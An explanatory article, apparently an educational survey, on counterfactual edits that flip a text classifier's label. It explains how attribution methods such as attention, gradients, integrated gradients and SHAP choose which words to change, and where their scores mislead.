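# Editing text to flip a classifier's label: how attribution scores guide the edits and where the edits mislead

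## What is a label-flipping edit, and what can it be evidence of?

A label-flipping edit changes a passage of text so that a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, gives it a different label that the editor chose in advance. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) gives a simple example in which changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie" switches a film review classifier's label from positive to negative. Researchers call the edited text a counterfactual because it shows which label the classifier would have given the original text if some of its words had been different.

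People make label-flipping edits to find out why a classifier made its decision, or to produce examples for training a better one. A writer may also take an edit as advice. These uses require different kinds of evidence, and a flipped label provides only one kind.

### Classifiers, probabilities and the decision boundary

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam and not-spam, or the names of a few hundred languages. Most classifiers learn from correctly labeled examples, and many also return a probability for each label.

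Logistic regression is a simple classifier of this kind, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use it to introduce the subject. Training gives every feature of a text (the presence of a certain word, say) a weight, positive if the feature speaks for the class and negative if it speaks against. The classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds, together with a constant called the bias. The sum z can be any number, so the sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

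σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of zero gives 0.5. The classifier outputs yes above 0.5 and no otherwise, and that threshold is the decision boundary. One can also picture the boundary as a surface through the space of all possible inputs, with the yes-texts on one side and the no-texts on the other.

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a request for help will succeed, and was trained on old requests labeled with their outcomes. Its bias is 0.2, and only three words have nonzero weights: "desperate" (−1.4), "please" (+0.3) and "excited" (+0.8). The request "I am desperate, please help" scores 0.2 − 1.4 + 0.3 = −0.9, which gives a 0.29 probability of success, so the classifier predicts failure. Replacing "desperate" with "excited" raises the score to 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the probability to 0.79, so the classifier now predicts success.

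When a classifier has only three word weights, anyone can see which word to change. BERT, the neural language model behind many classifiers in this literature, has 110 million parameters in its base version and no list of word weights to read, so researchers use attribution methods to estimate each word's influence.

### From deleted words to counterfactuals

The practice is older than the name. In their March 2011 working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, Martens and Provost proposed explaining a document's label by deleting words from it. A fuller version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in 2014. Their case came from online advertising, where firms use classifiers to keep their ads off pornographic or hateful pages. A table of weights for a million words is little help to a manager who has to justify blocking one page.

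Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words in a document such that removing all of them changes the document's class, but removing only some of them does not. For the toy request, "desperate" alone is an explanation, since the score without it is 0.5 and the probability 0.62. The pair "desperate" and "please" is not one, because removing "desperate" is enough to change the class. A minimal set in this sense need not be the smallest one, since a long document can have several of different sizes. For one page that a classifier had marked as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome". That word looked like a mistake until the researchers recalled that adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

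The term "counterfactual explanation" comes from data protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what a company could usefully tell a person about an automated decision without disclosing how its system works. In their standard example, a lender turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's notion of the closest possible world, which here means the smallest change to the facts that yields the other decision. They saw Martens and Provost's work as closely related to their own, but objected that its method of deleting words does not extend to adding words or to changing quantities like income.

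To find the closest world, Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the prediction f(x′) is far from the desired value y′. The second grows with the distance between the new input x′ and the original x. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the prediction is close enough to the target. This method suits inputs such as income, which can change by a pound at a time. But no word lies halfway between "desperate" and "excited", and the number of possible texts is enormous, so methods for text often pick out a few words and try replacing them.

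### The task, stated formally

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, collected 66 studies of such methods and put the common task in one line. Given a text x that the classifier f labels y, and a target class y′ other than y, find

c = argmin dist(x, c), subject to f(c) = y′

This picks the text closest to the original among all texts that receive the target label. Five edits to the toy request show how much the choice depends on the distance measure. The last column counts inserted, deleted and replaced words.

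| Edit to "I am desperate, please help" | Score | Probability of success | Label flips | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "please" | −1.2 | 0.23 | no | 1 |
| Add "excited", keep "desperate" | −0.1 | 0.48 | no | 1 |
| Delete "desperate" | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes | 1 |
| Replace "desperate" with "excited" | 1.3 | 0.79 | yes | 1 |
| Delete "desperate" and "please" | 0.2 | 0.55 | yes | 2 |

Two of the edits each change one word, so they tie. If a replacement counts as a deletion plus an insertion, plain deletion wins, even though it leaves the sentence "I am, please help", since the formula doesn't penalize broken English.

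It also does not specify what writes c. The classifier under study is called the explained model, and the program that edits the text is called the rewriter. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use separate models in *iFlip*. A large language model rewrites the text, and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the edit fails, the rewriter gets feedback and tries again. Other researchers ask a language model to edit an input it has already classified, so one model does both jobs.

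### Scoring an edit

Validity means that the edit worked. Over N texts, the survey measures it as the share of counterfactuals that received the target label:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(cᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

The symbol 1[…] stands for one if the condition holds and zero if it fails. The iFlip experiments, like those of McAleese and Keane, use a looser count, the share of texts whose label changed at all:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(cᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

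With two classes the formulas agree. With four news topics they can disagree, because only some of them count an edit that aims for sports but produces business as a flip. What f stands for makes a bigger difference. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, some studies use the explained model to judge the edited text, while others use a separate classifier, a vote among several models, or human annotators. A flip rate of 0.9 therefore measures something different when annotators judge the edits than when the explained model does.

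Minimality means that the edit changed little. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Jurafsky, in lecture slides on the subject, has an example with distance 5 if every operation costs 1, and 8 if substitutions cost 2. A computer finds the distance by filling in a table. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i items of one text and the first j items of the other, with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Then, in the recurrence that Jurafsky gives,

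D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + s }

where s is 0 if the two current items match and otherwise the price of a substitution. The items can be letters or words. Some researchers measure closeness of meaning instead. They convert each text into a vector e with a pretrained encoder and take the cosine of the angle between the vectors, e(x)·e(c) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(c)‖), which is near 1 for texts of similar meaning.

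Both measures say how far an edit went, and neither says how far it had to go. For that one needs the closest possible counterfactual, which nobody can find by checking every English text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got around this with inputs simple enough to list in full. They turned small tables into sentences, for instance a person's age and education, from which a language model had to predict an income above or below $50,000. Each of their three datasets had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. By asking for a prediction on every one, they mapped the model's whole decision boundary and could compute the excess distance of each edit:

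excess = d(x, c) − d(x, closest counterfactual)

They then asked each model to edit the inputs to flip its own predictions. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot the boundary by 16, 42 and 50 percent of the width of the three datasets. When asked for the smallest possible edit, it overshot by only one or two percent, but succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. Across all seven models, only 14.9 percent of the edits under that stricter prompt matched a closest counterfactual exactly. The inputs had only two to four features, so the figures do not carry over to essays or letters. But they do show that a model can flip its prediction every time with edits that give very little evidence of where the boundary lies.

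Fluency means that the result reads like something a person would write. The automatic measure is perplexity, which researchers usually compute with GPT-2, an older language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in forty, the perplexity would be 40. Lower is better, within limits: a rewriter can get a low perplexity by throwing out the original and writing something bland.

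Diversity applies when a method returns several counterfactuals for one text. It is the average distance between them, over all pairs:

diversity = (2 / (K(K−1))) Σ dist(cᵢ, cⱼ), for i < j

For the three successful edits in the table, the average is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 words. Wachter and colleagues wanted several counterfactuals because a single one may involve changing a fact that the person cannot alter, while another, slightly further from the original input, involves one that they can.

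No method does best on every measure. McAleese and Keane ran five of them on 1,000 short sentences from film reviews. CLOSS, which draws its replacement words from a masked language model (a model trained to fill blanks), flipped 96 percent of the labels with a median perplexity of 489. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals, had a much better perplexity of 139 but flipped 35 percent. The iFlip experiments show a similar trade-off between flipping labels and staying close to the original text. On news articles, the language model Qwen3-32B flipped 16 percent of the labels when given a plain request for a minimal edit, and its edits had a similarity of 0.86 to the originals. With several rounds of feedback, it flipped 98 percent, but similarity dropped to 0.47. A flip rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a method, because a method can flip more labels by making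 bigger changes.

### What has the edit changed?

Suppose someone sends the new request, "I am excited, please help", and the classifier's output changes. Anyone who can run the classifier can confirm the change.

A careful reader has to judge whether the text itself has changed class. If readers see no change and only the classifier's label switches, the edited text is called an adversarial example. Film reviews are easy to judge, because a review is positive if competent readers find it positive. Requests are harder, because readers can say only whether the new version looks like one that people would grant. They may well doubt it if the new version sounds excited, since an excited person does not obviously need help.

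The real-world outcome is whether anyone grants the request, which can't be determined from the classifier's label or a reader's judgment. The old requests containing "desperate" may have failed because they asked for more money, and replacing that word doesn't change the amount requested.

The founding papers already contain part of this point. Martens and Provost distinguish explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and expect an explanation of the model to also explain the world only when the model reflects reality. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The statement "With another star sign, you would not have trusted them" correctly describes that belief but provides no evidence about Capricorns.

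A change in the output, then, is the right evidence for explaining a decision, but one edit reveals only part of what the decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades. Some of the counterfactuals for its predictions changed a student's race, which proved that race affected those predictions. A counterfactual that left race alone would not have proved that race had no effect, just as replacing "desperate" does not show that "please" has no effect.

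When an edited text is added to a training set under its new label, that label must be true, because a classifier trained on false labels learns the wrong patterns. Some researchers therefore pay people to write the edits. The survey cites one project in which each edit took four to five minutes to make and check and cost about 80 cents.

Advising a writer requires evidence that an edit changes the outcome itself. In the loan example, flipping the label is enough, because the lender's system decides who gets the loan. The request classifier, however, only predicts what other people will do, and those people never see its output. Published evaluations seldom test whether edits change outcomes. The iFlip study asked people whether its edits offered practical, realistic steps towards a different result, and they preferred them to those of two rival methods. But the study had only three participants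 and ten news articles, and a news article has no result to obtain beyond its topic label.

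## How are the influential words found?

Most editing programs first choose which words to change and then look for replacements. Wang and colleagues describe several ways of choosing. Some programs pick words at random, some count how often each word occurs in a class, and some use a parser to find the adjectives and verbs, which often carry the sentiment. Unlike these approaches, attribution methods need to run the classifier. They give each word a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output, and the program changes the words with the highest scores.

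MiCE, an editing program from 2021, gets its scores from gradients. LEWIS, from the same year, picks words with above-average attention weights, and Polyjuice can use scores from LIME or SHAP. An editing program also needs a rule for how many words to change, such as the top three or every word above a threshold.

In the toy request classifier, each word's weight is its score, so the scores are unambiguous. For a neural network, attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things.

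### Attention weights

BERT and most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector from a mixture of all the tokens' vectors. An attention weight is one token's share in another token's mixture, so the weights within a mixture add up to 1. Each layer mixes several times in parallel, in units called heads. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for every text. For 20 tokens that makes 57,600 weights, which an editor has to reduce to one score per word.

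According to *Learning to Explain* (2026), the simplest method averages the attention heads of the last layer and ignores the other layers. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text, and a classifier usually predicts the label from the marker's final vector, so the marker's attention weight on each word serves as that word's score. But by the last layer, every vector already mixes information from several words, so a high weight at the position of "desperate" may reflect other words.

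Attention rollout tries to follow the content back to the words it came from. In the version that *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) sets out, one averages the heads of each layer into a table A and mixes it half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of each vector that bypasses the attention step. Multiplying the tables of all L layers gives the scores:

Â(l) = ½ A(l) + ½ I

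rollout = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and both layers of a small network have the attention rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). In the last layer alone, the second token gets 0.8 of the first token's attention. Averaging each layer's matrix with the identity matrix changes the rows to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the two averaged matrices gives a first row of (0.44, 0.56), so the second token still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. A word made of several tokens gets the sum of their scores.

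Both methods rely on attention weights, which record how much of a vector a layer passes on, but not what the vector contains or what the rest of the network does with it. Averaging also counts a head that hardly affects the output as much as one that determines it. And because attention weights are never negative, a high weight may belong to a word that supports the label or to one that counts against it. An editor who replaces a word that already supports the target class makes the label harder to flip.

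### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one nudges the input. An embedding in BERT's base version has 768 numbers, so each token's gradient has 768 numbers too, and there are two common ways to reduce them to one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use both:

gradient norm: sᵢ = ‖∂F/∂xᵢ‖

gradient × input: sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

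Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and F is the output. The norm measures only the size of the gradient. The dot product in the second formula also has a sign, so it can separate words that raise the output from words that lower it. This choice affects the results. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that taking a norm beat averaging the numbers for every attribution method in one standard test.

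With more than two classes, F must also be chosen carefully. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the score for the current label minus the score for the alternative. An editor who wants to turn a sports story into a business story needs this difference because a word can support both labels equally.

Plain gradients can miss an input that matters, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with a simple function. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input that could have raised the output. A classifier's output may well be similarly flat when the classifier is already confident in its label.

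### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full rise in the output.

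That agreement is no accident. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Adding up this rate from start to finish gives the total change, and integrated gradients divide that total among the inputs:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding. Computers approximate the integral with an average over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough.

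A baseline is harder to choose for text than for images, where a black picture can serve. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the embedding of the token that stands for a blank, the embedding of the token that pads short texts, and the mean of all embeddings. The choice can change the scores. The points along the path from the baseline to a word's embedding don't correspond to words either. One variant of the method bends the path so that it passes near real words, but it takes much more computing. Another replaces a single word with a blank and holds the rest of the sentence fixed.

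### Removing words

One can also skip the calculus and take words out. Leave-one-out scores a word by the drop in output when it is missing:

sᵢ = F(x) − F(x without word i)

One way to find the influential words is to remove each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's score changes. For a text of n words, this takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one for each removal, and it requires no access to the classifier's internals. Because only one word is removed at a time, the method can miss effects that appear only when two words are removed together.

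LIME scores words by making many copies of the text with random words missing, running the classifier on each copy, and fitting a linear model to the outputs. Copies that are more like the original count more in the fit. Each word's weight in the linear model is its attribution score.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Start with an empty text and add the words one at a time in some order, noting how far the output moves as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. Twenty words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the common version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of incomplete texts:

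φ = argmin Σ π(z) [F(z) − φ·z]²

Here z marks which words are present, and π(z) is the weight given to each incomplete text. Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, but they sum to F(x) minus the average output over a chosen set of baseline texts instead of F(x) minus F(x′).

Two attribution methods can both be complete and still assign different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each input. Setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero, even though the integrated gradient of x₂ is zero.

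### Equal scores, different edits

Let x₁ and x₂ each represent one word, with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 1) because the text contains both words.

Suppose first that F = x₁·x₂, so the classifier responds only when both words are present, as it might to "not bad". At the point (α, α) on the path, the gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, which is α. Integrating α from 0 to 1 gives x₁ a score of 0.5, and by symmetry x₂ gets the same score.

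Now suppose F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either word alone is enough, like "awful" or "terrible" in a bad review. At (α, α) the sum is 2α, so the gradient for each word is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. Each integral is therefore ½, and both words again score 0.5.

| | F = x₁·x₂ | F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
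| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Output without the first word | 0 | 1 |
| Output without both words | 0 | 0 |

An editor who sees scores of 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether to change one word or two. Changing one is enough for the product but has no effect for the capped sum. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, but both words in the capped sum score zero, which suggests that neither matters, even though together they produce the entire output. The minimal sets of Martens and Provost handle both cases correctly. The product has two sets of one word each, and the capped sum has a single set containing both words. Finding these sets requires searching through combinations of words.

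### Similarity to a class average

Embeddings suggest another kind of score. One could average the embeddings of all training texts in each class and ask which average a word lies closer to:

sᵢ = cos(eᵢ, μ_current) − cos(eᵢ, μ_target)

Here eᵢ is the word's embedding, and μ_current and μ_target are the averages for the current and target labels. A high score marks a word typical of the label the editor wants to remove. This formula is a construction, not an established method. The closest published methods are in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), which uses cosine similarity, dot products and distances between embeddings to score whole training examples by their importance to a prediction.

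The score can miss influential single words. "Not" occurs in both good and bad reviews, so its embedding should be about equally far from both class averages, yet deleting it can reverse a sentence's meaning. If the embeddings come from a general-purpose encoder, the score also contains no information about the classifier. It measures how language differs between the two classes, and the classifier may not have learned those differences.

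### Combining the scores

Attention, integrated gradients and embedding similarity have different blind spots, which is a reason to combine them. No standard method seems to combine all three, though many partial combinations exist. Wang and colleagues describe AC-MLM, which uses word frequency together with attention. Grad-SAM, one of the scores in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, combines attention weights with their gradients. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) runs integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on the same classifier but doesn't combine the results.

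A combination of all three would have to start by putting the scores on one scale, for instance by dividing each score's absolute value by the total for the text. Then it could take a weighted sum:

scoreᵢ = w₁·attentionᵢ + w₂·IGᵢ + w₃·similarityᵢ, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The numbers below are invented for the review "not funny, just loud", which a classifier has labeled negative. The weights are equal.

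| Word | Attention | Integrated gradients | Similarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| funny | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| just | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| loud | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

An editor who changes the top two words would replace "loud" and "funny" and leave "not" alone, although integrated gradients ranked "not" first. "Funny" ranks so high partly because the scaling removed the sign of its similarity score, which was −0.40 because the word lies close to the average of the positive reviews. With the sign restored, the sum for "funny" drops to 0.05 and "not" moves up to second place. Attention scores have no sign, so this correction doesn't apply to them.

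One can also compare each method's list of top words instead of adding scores. Here the top two words are "funny" and "loud" for attention and for similarity, and "not" and "loud" for integrated gradients. The intersection contains only "loud", which may be too little to flip the label. The union contains every word but "just", so changing all of its words would not be a small edit. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, favors such lists over averaged scores when methods agree on which features matter but not on their order.

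Choosing the weights for combining attribution methods is another problem. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) optimizes them for measures of robustness and faithfulness, and reports better results than any single method achieved. But any flaws in those measures will affect the weights. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) also objects, in work on image classifiers, that averaging two methods that reach opposite conclusions produces a number that supports neither.

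Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that a word is influential. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) compared attribution scores with the measured effects of changing features inside a language model. The attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. When all the methods pick out the same word, their agreement may therefore only reflect a shared error.

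### Testing the scores

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually drives the output. There is no agreed way to measure it, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found when they surveyed the field. The commonest tests remove words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the names of two of them to DeYoung and colleagues. If r is the set of top-scoring words and p is the probability of the predicted label,

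comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the scores are good, the first number should be large, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction, and the second should be small, because those words should be enough to support the prediction on their own.

We can apply both tests to the two worked cases, with the first word as r and the output in place of the probability. For the product, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 1, which is the best possible result for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency. For the capped sum, both are 0, which is the worst result for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency. The attribution scores were 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so the tests measure how the classifier combines its words as much as they measure the quality of the scores.

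Another test checks whether a method ranks the words in the same order as leave-one-out. The usual statistic is Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A low τ does not prove that a method is wrong, because leave-one-out itself misses words when others in the text provide the same evidence.

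A more basic problem with deletion is that it creates text nobody would write. If the output drops when "desperate" is deleted from "I am desperate, please help", the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a given kind of change and the model's training covered that kind of change. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes to the input, while people replace whole words, and deletion fails the second because training doesn't cover the broken sentences it creates.

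Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often deleting words makes a text abnormal, using two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They calculated how improbable 200 original sentences from film reviews were under each version, and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if it was more improbable than 99 percent of those. For the general-purpose version, deleting the top-scoring words made between 20 and 81 percent of the sentences abnormal, depending on which attribution method chose the words. Replacing the words with a blank token made at least 93 percent abnormal. When a second language model filled the gaps with new words, at most 11 percent were abnormal.

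The version of Gemma trained on the reviews gave almost no abnormal sentences, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that such models are resilient to damaged text. But the measure relies on the model's own probabilities, so the result could also mean that the extra training made the model worse at distinguishing normal English from abnormal English.

They then ran a faithfulness test that avoided broken sentences. They masked the top 10 percent of tokens and had the second model fill the gaps to try to change the label. Each time it failed, they masked another 10 percent, up to half the text. The better the scores, the fewer tokens they should need to mask. The averages below are for film review sentences, with one of their three rewriting models and the specially trained Gemma.

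| How the tokens were chosen | Average share masked |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% |
| At random | 44.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% |

The two most elaborate methods did about as well as chance, and a plain gradient norm did best. On news articles, the methods were within about two points of one another and of random choice. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients with only five points along the path, though, while Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 sufficient. More points might have improved the results.

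### The dispute over attention

A model with attention computes attention weights as part of every prediction, and for some years papers commonly presented these weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights do explain predictions. They mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

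Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on a large set of film reviews, but on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. The recurrent network seems to be part of the reason attention agreed so poorly, because by the time attention is computed, each position already holds information from its neighbors. When they used a simpler network that processes every word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on the same reviews and posts.

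In the second experiment, they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, and often came close to the largest difference their measure allows. In one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the altered version highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. They argued that both words cannot be the main reason for the label, so a picture of attention weights is misleading. When a network had recognized diabetes from a patient's hospital notes, however, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few telltale words indicate the diagnosis.

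Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but criticized the second. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted weights by hand, separately for each text, and so had not shown that a trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

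They proposed their own tests. One forced all the attention weights to be equal. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights hardly mattered there and the dataset could not settle the dispute. Another test gave the original model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The original model's weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

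Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, but the weights could not differ from the originals as much as those inserted by hand. The simpler network usually did badly when given these new weights, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes notes.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". An editor only needs to know whether changing a highly weighted word will change the output. The first experiment, which both sides accept, is evidence on that question, and it counts against attention. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by altering the attention weights of trained classifiers. They found that attention is a noisy guide to importance, and that ranking the weights by gradient often works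 better than ranking them by size.

In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), methods that use attention alone were also notably weaker at explaining text classifiers. But attention can be useful when combined with other information. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) multiplies attention by its gradient and adds information about each word that the network learns for the task. Removing words in the order of these scores usually flipped the label sooner than following the order from leave-one-out or integrated gradients.

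### What complete scores cannot reveal

The two worked cases showed a pair of classifiers with equal attribution scores but different behavior. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

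For a model F with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the feature's score to be F(1) − F(0), whatever happens in between. The functions F(x) = x and F(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1, so both give a score of 1. If the input rises to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1, but the second falls to 0.88. A positive score is therefore not enough to tell whether increasing x will raise the output.

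The theorem extends this to many features. Pick any behavior near the input and any score, and some model has both, because one can adjust the model far from the input until the score comes out right. It follows that for any test based on such scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behavior in which the test detects it, and specificity is the share of cases without the behavior in which the test correctly reports that it is absent. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which is already on the limit.

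The result applies only if the class of models is rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are, and its rates are worst cases over all models in the class. For a linear model, the scores are exactly right. The theorem also concerns small changes to the input, whereas deleting a word replaces it with the baseline. Completeness does compare the input with the baseline, but it only fixes the effect of removing every word at once, and an editor wants to remove one or two.

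Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. One test was whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. The study didn't include text, but the near-random results of KernelSHAP and integrated gradients in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment are consistent with these results.

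Their alternative is to test the model directly. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the goal is to find out whether a 5 percent change in the feature ever moves the output by 1 percent. By their formula, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92 percent for five trials. With ten features that may interact, the number of trials grows to about 20,000. Short texts are more manageable. A 20-word sentence needs 20 runs to test every single deletion and another 190 to test every pair, which is enough to detect a capped sum of two words. The deletions still leave broken sentences, but one can fill the gaps with plausible substitutes.

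The runs have to use the model being explained. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one by comparing the effects of deletions across models that answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Typical agreement was 0.451 for whole sentences. For single words it fell to 0.168, and the models barely agreed on whether a deletion pushed the answer towards yes or no.

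Other recent tests are more encouraging. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to score small edits to the internal vectors of two language models, then undid the edits one at a time to measure their effects. The median correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other. However, they edited vectors rather than words, and five of the ten edits they tested in each text were those with the largest scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would.

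In a test more relevant to editing, Xie took pairs of texts that differ only in a small insertion or deletion of sentiment and checked whether attribution could locate the difference. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), attribution scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, so it did little better than guessing when sentiment had been removed. All the word scores described here have a similar limit. They rank only words already in the text, so they can't identify a missing word, such as "excited", that would make a request succeed.

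## Where do the replacement phrases come from?

In "The chicken was delicious", a high attribution score on "delicious" identifies the word to change but not what to replace it with. A good replacement has to move the classifier towards the target class and fit the sentence. "Bland" and "rude" are both negative words, for example, but only "bland" makes sense as a description of chicken.

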